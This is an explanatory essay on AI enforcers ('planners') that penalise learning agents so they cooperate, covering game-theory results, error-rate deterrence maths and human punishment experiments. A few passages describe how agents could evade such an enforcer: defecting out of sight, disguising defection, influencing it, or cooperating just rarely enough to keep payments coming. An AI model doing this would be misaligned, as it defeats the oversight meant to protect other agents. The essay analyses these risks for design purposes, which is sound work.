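# When a third-party enforcer can make AI agents cooperate

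## The proposal to police learning agents, and the doubt about it

In a social dilemma, each agent has a reason to defect, meaning to serve itself at the group's expense, although all would do better if all cooperated. Countries that would each rather leave cutting emissions to the others are in a social dilemma, and so are herders whose animals graze a common pasture. Parties that meet repeatedly can answer defection with defection, which makes cooperation the better policy over time. Reputation also encourages cooperation when third parties are watching, and so do social norms. Where these are too weak, a society can attach new consequences to the actions, as it does through the police and the courts. Economists call the study of how to do this mechanism design.

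An enforcer is a third party, human or machine, that observes agents and penalises some of their actions. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) asked whether a machine could be the enforcer for other machines. They used a small learning program, the planner, that could give rewards as well as penalties. When it oversaw pairs of even simpler learning programs that otherwise ended up defecting, the pairs came to cooperate about 99% of the time. An online commenter replied that this might not carry over to complicated settings and agents near human level. Judging either the result or the doubt requires knowing which games the programs played.

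### Three games with a reason to defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In the 2018 version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who defects therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Because defecting always gives a player 1 more, two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

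The temptation, $g$, is what an agent gains by defecting when there is no enforcer. Here $g = 1$. A player who switches from defection to cooperation loses 1 and raises the other player's payoff by 3, so each switch adds 2 to the group's total payoff.

Game theorists write $R$ for the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for a lone defector and $S$ for a lone cooperator. Baumann and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection ($R > P$), cooperating alone ($R > S$) and an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator ($R > (T+S)/2$), and players still have some reason to defect. That reason may be what they call greed, the gain $T - R$ from exploiting a cooperator, or fear, the loss $P - S$ from cooperating alone. Each is a reason to defect if it is positive.

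| Game | $R$ | $T$ | $S$ | $P$ | Greed ($T-R$) | Fear ($P-S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, greed and fear. Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers head for each other, has only greed. A player does better by defecting against a cooperator, but by giving way to a defector. (Greed has to stay below 1 in this version, because otherwise taking turns exploiting each other would do at least as well as mutual cooperation.) In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch something smaller alone. Neither gains by letting down a partner who turns up, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner won't.

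*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Chicken has two equilibria in which exactly one player defects, and a third in which both players randomise. In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria, so two hunters who already trust each other don't need an enforcer to keep them cooperating.

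### How the planner learns what to pay

A learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error from the rewards it receives, and its reward function is the rule that scores its behaviour in training and so shapes what it learns to pursue. The learners of 2018 were about as simple as learners get. A single number $\theta$ fixes the probability of cooperating,

$$P(C) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}},$$

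and after each episode the learner shifts $\theta$ by a small step in whichever direction raises its own expected reward. Each episode is one round of the game. The learner has no memory of what the other player did before, so it cannot retaliate or build a reputation. Any cooperation must come from the payoffs or from the planner.

The planner sees both players' actions, then adds a positive or negative amount $r_i^p$ to each player $i$'s reward $r_i$. Each player learns from the sum $r_i + r_i^p$. The planner cannot intervene in any other way, such as by blocking an action or changing the course of the game. Its objective $V$ is the total of the players' original rewards, excluding its own payments.

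If payments were unlimited, the planner could easily remove the dilemma by paying each player whatever the other players had earned, so that every player's reward equaled the group's total. Baumann and colleagues capped the payment at 3 per player, which rules out this method in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator who meets a defector would be due 4. The cap is still three times what a player gains by defecting, so the planner can always offset that gain.

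What it lacks at the start is any idea of how to use that force, and ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to supplying one. An ordinary learner tries something, looks at whether its score went up, and adjusts. But the planner's payments have no direct effect on its score, because $V$ counts only the original rewards. The payments change how the players learn, the players then act differently, and only then does $V$ move. The solution is to have the planner look one learning step ahead. It asks what the total will be after each player has made its next adjustment, and changes its payments so as to raise that later total. For small steps this gives the rule

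$$\Delta\theta_p = \eta_p \sum_{i} \eta_i \,\bigl(\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^{p}\bigr)^{T}\, \nabla_i V .$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the planner's settings, $V_i^p$ is what player $i$ expects to receive from the planner, and $\eta_p$ and $\eta_i$ are the step sizes of the planner and player $i$. The factor $\nabla_i V$ is the effect on the total reward of a small change in player $i$'s behaviour. The factor $\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^p$ is the effect of a small change in the payments on the direction of player $i$'s next step. The rule multiplies these two factors for each player and sums the results. The planner works out which way each learner would have to move for the group to do better, then shifts the incentives so that the learner's next step goes more in that direction.

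In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each switch from defection to cooperation raises the total payoff by 2, so $\nabla_i V$ always points towards cooperation. A larger payment for cooperating, or a larger penalty for defecting, shifts the learner's next step in that direction, so the planner keeps increasing them. The learners continue to move towards defection until the difference in payments between cooperating and defecting exceeds the temptation, which is 1. They then move towards cooperation.

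The idea of anticipating another agent's learning comes from an earlier method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each player tries to shape its opponent's learning to its own advantage. Baumann and colleagues gave the same foresight to an outside planner that tries to maximize the players' total reward. They also gave the planner a small penalty for the incentives it hands out, so that it has a reason to stop when they are no longer necessary.

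### Results in the matrix games

Two learners played 4,000 episodes of each game. Each began with a 25% probability of cooperating, so the probability of mutual cooperation started at about 6%. The table shows that probability at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner on | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
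| 4,000 episodes after the planner's removal | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner may only redistribute rewards | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner works from estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Without a planner, the learners fail in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, both players end up defecting, and the total reward is about 2 out of a possible 6. In Chicken the total is 5.44, close to the 5.5 that results when one player defects and the other gives way, so the group loses little but the player who gives way loses a good deal.

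With the planner on, mutual cooperation reaches roughly 99% in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner at first rewarded cooperation, which it seldom had to do because cooperation was still the rarer action. Once the players cooperated most of the time, a reward would have been due in nearly every round and a penalty in hardly any, so the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on penalties for defection. As defections became rare, the amount it handed out fell towards zero. Greed and fear, recalculated to include the planner's rewards and penalties, had both dropped below zero early on, so the players were no longer in a social dilemma.

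Removing the planner affects the games differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell to 0.48%, because defecting always gives a player 1 more reward and only the prospect of a penalty had kept the learners from doing it. The average total reward afterwards was 2.60, somewhat higher than the 2.02 for learners that never had a planner, and it varied a lot between runs. In some runs, one of the two players was probably still moving toward defection.

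Cooperation survives in the Stag Hunt, at 99.6%, because of the game's payoffs. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ exceeds one half. Learners that start with a 25% chance of cooperating are below that threshold and end up in mutual defection. The planner only has to raise them above it once, after which their own rewards lead them to cooperate.

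Chicken falls in between, at 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points across runs. Baumann and colleagues say that one or both players go back to defecting because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken. That doesn't explain why the fall is so much smaller than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs may. A player gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator, instead of 1, and once one player defects, the other does better by continuing to cooperate. Average total reward stayed high, at 5.73, which is consistent with one player moving towards defection while the other keeps cooperating. The fall may well have been unfinished, since the same learners end at 3.7% when no planner has ever been present, so 53.8% shouldn't be read as the level at which Chicken settles.

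Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner with no budget of its own, which could only move reward from one player to the other. In Chicken this restriction made almost no difference. Neither player wants mutual defection in that game, so the planner mainly has to stop one player from exploiting the other, which it can do by moving reward from the exploiter to the victim. In the Stag Hunt the planner has to make mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better. Both players have acted the same way in each of those outcomes, so a transfer between them achieves nothing. Mutual cooperation fell to 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce those figures, so the planner seems to have either succeeded or failed outright in each run.

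The last row of the table is the most informative about real use. In the other conditions the planner had the exact value function, which gave each player's expected earnings and how they would change with a small change in behaviour. Here it had to estimate these quantities from the rewards in the rounds played. Mutual cooperation dropped to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, with spreads of about 20 points, and to 96.0% in the Stag Hunt. The planner's average payments per round also rose from 0.77 to 3.31 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 0.45 to 4.89 in the Stag Hunt, where the cap would allow 6 for two players.

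Baumann and colleagues suspect that even imprecise incentives can work in the Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there, so the learners stay once they reach it. In the other two games, the incentives have to keep counteracting the players' temptation to defect, and errors in the payments do harm for as long as the game goes on. Even the estimating planner's rule used the learners' internal parameters. Baumann and colleagues call this a restrictive assumption and propose that a planner without such access could infer the parameters from the players' actions, but they left testing this to future work.

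### Larger settings

The method is not limited to two players. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners came to cooperate with high probability under the planner and to defect without it. The setting was otherwise as simple as before, since each player still made one choice between two actions and the planner still saw every move.

Four years later Baumann reported a harder test in his thesis. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid and pick up coins of either colour. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. Cooperation means leaving the other agent's coins alone. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero points. The learners were now small neural networks, and the planner still had full access to their actions, their positions and each learner's value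 function.

Baumann calls the results mixed. Over five training runs of 250,000 episodes, the total reward ended at least somewhat above zero, but some runs brought only a minor improvement and none brought full cooperation. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes. Often one agent did much better than the other, and in one run an agent did far worse than it would have if both had grabbed everything. Baumann does not claim to know why, but he suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or punishing the agents for picking up coins in general, without distinguishing the right colour from the wrong one.

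If that is what happened, the planner failed because it applied the wrong rule, even though it had all the force it needed and could see everything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two actions is always better for the group, but in the Coin Game the same move can be cooperation or defection, depending on who makes it and the coin's colour. Even that small complication was apparently enough to cause problems for the planner.

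### The critic's three points

*Mechanism design for AI*, a 2018 essay by Baumann, explains the planner's purpose. He expects technology to keep solving the problems that nature poses, which would leave conflicts between agents as the main problems. He worries that conflicts between future AI systems could escalate, with very bad outcomes. Such conflicts would not arise if a single system quickly came to dominate all others, but he thinks that is relatively unlikely. He proposes centralised or decentralised "policing AIs" that would stop other agents from doing harm, as human police do. He describes the 2018 experiment as an attempt at this in a simplified setting.

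GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the discussion forum LessWrong, lists his link to the essay under 18 July 2018, with three comments. One commenter below *Mechanism design for AI* called the paper interesting but doubted that it would apply in "any sort of complicated environment, among agents anywhere near human level", because the police would have to know the right thing to do and the agents would have to be unable to get around the policing. The commenter also asked whether the idea is meant for cases where one cannot simply alter the agents' reward function. Another commenter objected that the planner's pattern of payments amounts to the kind of extortion *Implicit extortion* describes.

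An enforcer must know what is right, but it doesn't need a list of right actions. It can use another standard of conduct, meaning any rule or measure for deciding whether an action was right, as long as it can tell how each action bears on that standard. For example, nobody told the planner which action was cooperative. It inferred this from each action's effect on the total reward. In the matrix games, the planner had both the standard and the means of applying it because it had access to the table of payoffs.

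Suppose that the agents of several companies book loading slots at a shared warehouse, and one of them books ten and uses six. That might be hoarding or sensible cover for late lorries. To judge it by the total, the enforcer would have to know what each slot was worth to every company. Only the companies know this, and each has a reason to overstate its need. In practice, somebody must either supply a rule that the enforcer can apply to what it sees, or find a way to get honest information about what the agents stand to gain. The Coin Game suggests that leaving the planner to discover the rule by itself is not a safe default, even when the information is perfect.

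Agents might get round the police through evasion, which covers anything an agent does to lower its chance of a penalty while still defecting. Evasion was impossible in the 2018 experiment, because a learner could only cooperate or defect and the planner saw which it did. An agent with more freedom might defect out of sight, disguise a defection as something else, or try to influence the enforcer. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that agents in adversarial settings may have an incentive to conceal their inner workings, and they recommend building agents whose intentions are as transparent as possible. That is reasonable, but it depends on the cooperation of whoever builds the agents. Economists have since taken up the general problem. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* describes a new working paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris on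 how to govern an agent whose true capabilities and objectives one cannot fully observe.

A player could also get round the planner without concealing anything. The planner pays for cooperation while it is rare and stops once it is common, so a player that understood this would have a reason to cooperate just rarely enough to keep the payments coming. The learning rule assumes instead that each player takes the current payments as given and moves a small step towards higher reward. The learners of 2018 could not have found the strategy, because they adjust a single probability by its immediate effect on their reward and have no model of the planner. An LLM agent, which is run by a large language model, can read a rule and reason about it before acting, so the assumption behind the one-step forecast looks doubtful for such an agent.

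The commenter's question about the reward function helps show where an enforcer would be useful. A developer who trains all the agents could write the group's interest into their rewards and might need no enforcer. An enforcer makes more sense among agents that have different owners or have already finished training, but the experiment did not test such agents. The planner's payment was added directly to the reward total each player learned from, so a penalty was the same as an edited reward function. The 98.7% in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore shows that a planner can find altered rewards under which simple learners learn to cooperate. The experiment could not show how an agent would respond if its aims were already fixed and the penalty were one more fact to plan around.

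## Working out how often the enforcer must be right

The 2018 planner saw every move its learners made, so it never had to guess whether a player had defected. Most enforcers will sometimes have to guess, so they will miss some defections and penalise some agents that cooperated. An agent that plans around penalties will take both kinds of error into account, and a short calculation shows how frequent the errors can be before cooperating is no longer in its interest.

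### The condition for deterrence

Suppose the enforcer penalises a defecting agent with probability $y$, the hit rate, and a cooperating agent with probability $x$, the false-penalty rate. A penalty costs the agent $F$, in the same units as the temptation $g$. Defecting then brings the agent $g$ and costs it $yF$ on average, while cooperating costs it $xF$ on average. The agent does better by cooperating when

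$$F(y - x) > g.$$

Deterrence depends on the gap between how often the enforcer penalises defectors and how often it penalises cooperators. An enforcer that penalises 90% of defectors and 60% of cooperators deters defection as well as one that penalises 30% of defectors and no cooperators, because both gaps are 30 points. Economists apply the same reasoning to courts. In the standard theory of law enforcement, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012).

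In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes two herders who share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both keep to their share of the animals the meadow can feed, and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. The temptation to overgraze is therefore 1, whatever the other herder does. A central authority then imposes a penalty of 2 on overgrazing. If the authority never errs, a herder who overgrazes beside a cooperator earns 9 instead of the 10 from cooperating, so both cooperate.

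Suppose the authority judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, so that $y = 0.7$ and $x = 0.3$. If the other herder cooperates, cooperating earns a herder $10 - 0.3 \times 2 = 9.4$ on average, and overgrazing earns $11 - 0.7 \times 2 = 9.6$. Overgrazing is still the better choice, so both herders do it and lose 1.4 each on average, which is worse than the zero they would each get with no authority.

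If the enforcer is right with the same probability $a$ about cooperators and defectors, then $y = a$ and $x = 1 - a$, and the condition becomes

$$a > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2F}.$$

For the herders, this gives Ostrom's threshold of 75%. In the 2018 Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation is also 1. With a penalty of 3, the most the planner could take from a player, the enforcer must be right more than two thirds of the time. The 70% accurate enforcer that didn't work for the herders would work here, because the penalty is three times the temptation instead of twice.

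In both of these games, the temptation to defect is the same whether or not the other player cooperates, but in Chicken and the Stag Hunt it depends on what the other player does. When everyone already cooperates, $F(y-x)$ only has to exceed greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, to keep them cooperating. To make cooperation the better choice whatever the others do, it also has to exceed fear, the gain from defecting against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, this means $F(y-x)$ must exceed 1 for hunters who expect the other player to defect. If the group starts out defecting, the larger of greed and fear is the safer value for $g$.

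### What errors cost the agents that cooperate

The condition implies that a large enough penalty can make up for poor accuracy, provided that $y$ is larger than $x$. But each cooperator then loses $xF$ on average, which grows with the penalty. The table gives results for the Prisoner's Dilemma when both kinds of error are equally likely. Before penalties, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1.

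| Accuracy | Penalty needed (just over) | Average loss to a cooperator | What a cooperator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.11 | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 67% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 55% | 10 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | none works | – | – |

At 60% the false penalties use up everything the players gain by cooperating. Below that, the enforcer can still make them cooperate, but they would be better off defecting with no enforcer present. Where that point lies depends on how much there is to gain. The herders gain 10 each from mutual cooperation, so for them an accuracy of about 53% would do, if the authority could impose a penalty of 20 or so. (If the penalty is a fine that the enforcer shares out equally among everyone, the group as a whole gets the money back, though the agents it wrongly fined are still out of pocket.)

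An enforcer that is right 50% of the time penalises cooperators as often as defectors. Cooperating then doesn't lower an agent's chance of being penalised, so a larger penalty gives it no more reason to cooperate. If the enforcer penalises defectors less often than cooperators ($y < x$), for instance because defectors are better at looking innocent, each increase in the penalty makes defection more attractive.

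An enforcer can often trade one error for the other by asking for more or less evidence before it acts. Suppose that a strict version penalises 60% of defectors and 2% of cooperators, and a lenient version 95% and 25%. The gaps are 58 and 70 points, so the lenient version deters better with any given penalty. With a temptation of 1, though, the strict version only needs a penalty of 1.72 instead of 1.43, and it costs each cooperator 0.03 instead of 0.36. The smallest loss that still deters is

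$$\frac{x\,g}{y-x} = \frac{g}{y/x - 1},$$

which depends on the ratio of the two rates. If something limits the penalty, the enforcer should look for the widest gap between $y$ and $x$. If it can set the penalty freely, it should look for the highest ratio, which usually means demanding more evidence and penalising harder.

### People who punish on unreliable information

The calculation takes the error rates as given, but in groups where members punish each other, those rates depend on how people act on doubtful evidence. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni expected people to punish less when the evidence was doubtful. They put 192 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, into groups of four for ten periods. Each player received 20 units per period and could pay any number into a common pot. Every unit paid in returned 0.4 units to each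 of the four players, so the payer lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each player then saw a figure for what every other player had paid, and in most conditions could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone. Depending on the condition, the figure was accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise it was a random wrong number.

People punished more often as the information got worse: on 12.8% of occasions when it was always accurate, 17.5% at 90% accuracy and 25.2% at 50%. Each punishment was slightly milder when the information was poor, but total punishment still rose. The difference between full and 50% accuracy is statistically significant, but the 90% condition doesn't differ significantly from either. People also responded less to the figures they saw. In Grechenig and colleagues' regression, a given drop in the reported payment raised punishment only about a third as much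 at 50% accuracy as at full accuracy. Errors in the figures already narrow the gap between $y$ and $x$, and this weaker response narrows it further.

With accurate information, players contributed 16.8 units on average when they could punish and 9.2 when they could not. At 50% accuracy, groups that could punish contributed 11.3 units, not significantly more than the 8.8 units from groups that could not. The groups without punishment also earned more, realising 44% of the possible gain from cooperating, compared with 10% for the groups that could punish. Punishing was optional, so the groups that had the option could have got the better result by not using it.

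The 90% condition is the more worrying one for anybody building an enforcer, because 90% accuracy sounds good. Payments into the pot were hardly lower, at 16.4 units, but the cost of punishing used up most of what cooperation earned. In the last five periods, the groups realised only 44% of the possible gain, against 69% with accurate information. That was not significantly different from the roughly 35% realised by groups without punishment.

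Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, also varied the strength of punishment. Their 339 students at the University of New South Wales played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either contributed 20 points, which gave all three players 10 each, or refused and kept them. In the noisy conditions, the public record had a 10% chance of showing a contribution as a refusal, but it always showed refusals correctly. Each point a player spent on punishment took 3 points from the target under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment, which had no cap on the loss.

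| Condition | Contribution (of 20) | Net points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate record, no punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| Accurate record, regular punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Accurate record, strong punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| Noisy record, no punishment | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Noisy record, regular punishment | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Noisy record, strong punishment | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With an accurate record, the stronger the punishment, the better the results. With a noisy record, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left people with lower earnings than they had without punishment. That loss is significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regressions but not in their simpler comparison of group averages, so it is less certain than it sounds in the paper's abstract. Strong punishment brought earnings back to roughly the level without punishment. These results fit the condition reasonably well.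 A penalty too weak to deter only causes losses, because the punishing never stops, while a strong one causes losses but at least produces cooperation.

Players in both experiments punished each other at their own expense, unlike an outside enforcer with fixed rules. Ambrus and Greiner (2019) later compared ways of deciding on a punishment in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, and found that voting led to more cooperation and higher payoffs, whether or not the players' information was accurate. Voting seems to have helped mainly by stopping individuals from punishing contributors, which lowers $x$. It can also average out honest mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, which is enough for Ostrom's herders to cooperate. But three copies of the same language model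 would probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Where behaviour departs from the formula

The experiment closest to an outside enforcer, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran's *Judicial error and cooperation* (2016), supports the formula on one point. It studied formal sanctions against people who contribute nothing to a common pot. Errors undermined cooperation, and punishing contributors did as much harm as letting free riders go. When subjects could choose which error to prevent, they preferred letting free riders go to punishing contributors. The formula gives a reason for that preference, since only false penalties directly reduce a cooperator's payoff.

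The model is less successful at predicting how people react to a penalty they didn't deserve. In the model, an agent that already knows $x$ learns nothing from a false penalty, so it has no reason to change. But in the Bonn experiment, people who had paid in at least the average cut their next payment by about half a unit for every punishment point they received, while those who had paid in less raised theirs by about 0.7 units per point. Ambrus and Greiner also found that punished contributors became less likely to contribute. The effect was weaker if the public record had been wrong, so it may help to let an agent see that its penalty was a mistake. For agents that react like this, a false penalty does more damage than its share of $xF$.

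People also cooperated when the formula predicts they wouldn't. In the Australian experiment the temptation was 10 points, since a contributor gave up 20 and got 10 back. Judging by the average punishment after each kind of record, refusing to contribute in the noisy conditions drew about 5 points more in penalties than contributing did under regular punishment, and about 7.6 more under strong punishment. Both are below 10 points, yet players contributed 48% of the time under regular punishment and 80% under strong punishment. Part of the explanation may be that in groups with a credible threat, few players refused to contribute, so the averages come mostly from groups where the threat was weak. The players also met for 50 rounds, so refusing in one round could lead others to contribute less in later ones.

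The formula also treats the size of a penalty and the gap in its probability as interchangeable, so that doubling one is as good as doubling the other. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, the economists Florian Baumann (not the Baumann behind the 2018 planner) and Tim Friehe studied a game in which one player could take from another and a third could punish. The expected probability of punishment strongly influenced potential takers, but the size of the sanction did not. Sousa (2010) also found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. Size did matter in the Australian experiment, where strong punishment brought far more contributions than regular punishment. Still, a builder who uses rare, heavy penalties is relying on size, which has weaker support than probability.

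All of these subjects were human. A simple learner like the ones from 2018 should follow the formula on average, though random penalties will slow its learning. An LLM agent that has read the rules will act on the rates it believes, which may be wrong.

### Penalising agents that punish defectors

A false penalty does more harm if it falls on a cooperator who helps with enforcement, though the analysis so far has treated all cooperators alike. Ostrom thought that herders who had agreed on their own rules would watch each other and report violations, because each has an interest in the agreement. An outside enforcer that wrongly penalises such agents harms them and also removes a source of deterrence.

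Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues studied this with a computer model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (August 2026). Ten thousand simulated players on a grid play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 0 for a lone cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Some always defect and some only cooperate. Others cooperate and give up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of any defector they meet, or to reward cooperators. An outside institution takes 1 point per interaction from the types it targets.

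Cooperation was highest when the institution penalised only defectors. Penalising peer punishers as well cancelled part of the gain. Penalising only peer punishers drove cooperation almost to zero, lower than with no institution. Peer punishers are themselves cooperators, so penalising them reduces the number of cooperators and frees defectors from the neighbours who punished them.

Even the best policy did not stop cooperation from declining. When peer punishment was weak compared with its cost, cooperation died out whatever the institution did. When peer punishment was strong, penalising defectors slowed the decline, but under a third of the initial cooperation remained at the end of the run. The condition for deterrence suggests why. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and the institution takes only 1, so its penalty is too small even though it never misidentifies anyone.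 The penalty can make the difference only where peer punishment already provides most of the deterrence.

An enforcer could easily penalise a peer punisher by mistake, because punishing a defector tends to look unfriendly. At the shared warehouse, an agent might refuse to swap loading slots with another that has been hoarding them. An enforcer that sees only the refusal may count it as defection. A builder should therefore check the false-penalty rate separately for agents responding to another agent's defection.

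### Estimating the temptation and the two error rates

All the quantities in the condition can be estimated before the enforcer goes into use.

1. **Measure the temptation without the enforcer.** Run the agents in a simulation, hold the others' behaviour fixed, and compare what an agent earns by defecting with what it earns by cooperating. Repeat this with mostly cooperative and mostly defecting partners and keep the largest difference. Agents with different owners may value the same gain differently, and the condition has to hold for the one that gains most. If an owner won't reveal what its agent stands to gain, use an upper bound.

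2. **Stage actions whose status is already known.** Someone other than the enforcer has to decide which of them are defections. The set should include defections that look innocent and cooperative acts that look suspicious, such as the refusal to deal with a hoarder.

3. **Run the whole enforcement process on them.** The hit rate is the share of staged defections that end in a penalty, and the false-penalty rate is the share of staged cooperative acts that do. A defection that nobody examines counts as a miss. Testing only the part of the system that judges evidence will make $y$ look too high if the enforcer examines one action in ten.

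4. **Allow for chance.** Suppose the enforcer penalises 170 of 200 staged defections and 20 of 400 cooperative acts. The estimates are $y = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, but with samples of this size $y$ could plausibly be as low as 0.80 and $x$ as high as 0.07. With a temptation of 1, the point estimates call for a penalty above 1.25, and the cautious figures for one above about 1.37.

5. **Check what cooperators will pay.** With the cautious figures the average loss $xF$ is about 0.10 per action. If this is close to what an agent gains when the group cooperates, the enforcer needs better evidence before it needs a bigger penalty.

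6. **Keep staging defections after the launch.** Defections that the enforcer misses leave no trace in its own records, and agents that learn to hide will lower $y$ over time. For $x$, have someone re-examine a random sample of cooperative acts, including those that drew no penalty.

The share of penalties that are deserved is a poor substitute for these two rates, because it also depends on how common defection is. Suppose an enforcer with $y = 0.9$ and $x = 0.05$ judges 1,000 actions, of which 20 are defections. It penalises 18 defections and 49 cooperative acts, so nearly three quarters of its penalties are mistakes, partly because almost everyone is cooperating. It still deters any agent whose temptation is below 85% of the penalty. If half the actions were defections, about 95% of the same enforcer's penalties would be deserved, but its effect on an agent's incentives would be exactly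 the same.

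## Establishing what the right action is

To measure an enforcer's hit rate, we must first know which of the staged actions were defections. Defections are obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with most shared resources the same action can be harmless at one time and ruinous at another, so someone has to supply a standard of conduct for telling which it is.

### When picking an apple is a defection

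*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple resource of this kind. Learners walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. Eaten apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. If the learners eat every apple in an area, nothing grows there until the game restarts.

Researchers have since built several variants. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives the growth rates for one of them, Commons Harvest. In each time step, an eaten apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back if at least three apples remain within two squares of it, 0.5% if two remain and 0.1% if one remains. If none remain, it never grows back.

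In a patch of five apples arranged in a cross, each apple is within two squares of all the others. The table shows how much this patch produces if the agents keep it at a given number of apples.

| Apples kept in the patch | Empty places | Chance of regrowth per place and step | New apples per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5% | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 15 |
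| 1 | 4 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Picking from a full patch helps the group because a full patch can't grow. A group that takes two apples and then always leaves three gets about 52 apples in 1,000 steps, while a group that takes everything at once gets 5.

Now suppose one agent takes one of the last three. It gains 1 point, and the patch needs about 67 steps on average to get back to three. In that time the group would otherwise have picked about 3.3 apples. If $n$ agents share the harvest equally, the agent's own share of this loss is $3.3/n$, so its temptation is

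$$g = 1 - \frac{3.3}{n}.$$

With two or three agents, the temptation is negative, so taking the apple is a mistake because the agent loses more than it gains. With five agents the temptation is about 0.33, and with sixteen, the number in the standard version of Commons Harvest, it is about 0.79.

The last apple matters far more. If everyone leaves it alone, the patch takes a little over 300 steps on average to return to three apples. With 1,000 steps left, it would then yield roughly 34 more. An agent that takes the last apple gains 1 point, and the group loses all of those future apples. But with only 50 steps left, the patch would almost never recover in time, so the group loses very little if someone takes the apple.

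The right action also depends on what other agents do. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) point out that leaving the last apple in a patch, which they call "endangered", helps only if all players leave it. Two agents can also do damage without either being greedy. If both see four apples and each takes one in the same step, only two are left.

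Cooperating in the orchard therefore means adjusting behaviour over hundreds of steps to the state of the patch, the time left and what the other agents do. An enforcer that sees only an agent picking an apple cannot tell whether that agent is cooperating.

### Judging by a rule or by the result

A rule-based standard compares the action with a description of what is allowed, such as "take an apple only from a patch that has at least four". An outcome-based standard is based on the action's effect on some measure of welfare. The 2018 planner of Baumann and colleagues used an outcome-based standard, with the players' total reward as the measure.

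An enforcer like this needs to know the effects of actions rather than which action is right. A matrix game's payoff table lists all of these effects, but to judge a single pick in the orchard, the planner would need the growth rates, the time left and a forecast of everyone's behaviour for the next few hundred steps. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) see this as a general weakness of game theory. Anyone who writes down a payoff matrix has to know or assume how individual actions combine into incentives. They argue that nobody fully understands this for systems such as fisheries and forests, where social and ecological processes interact.

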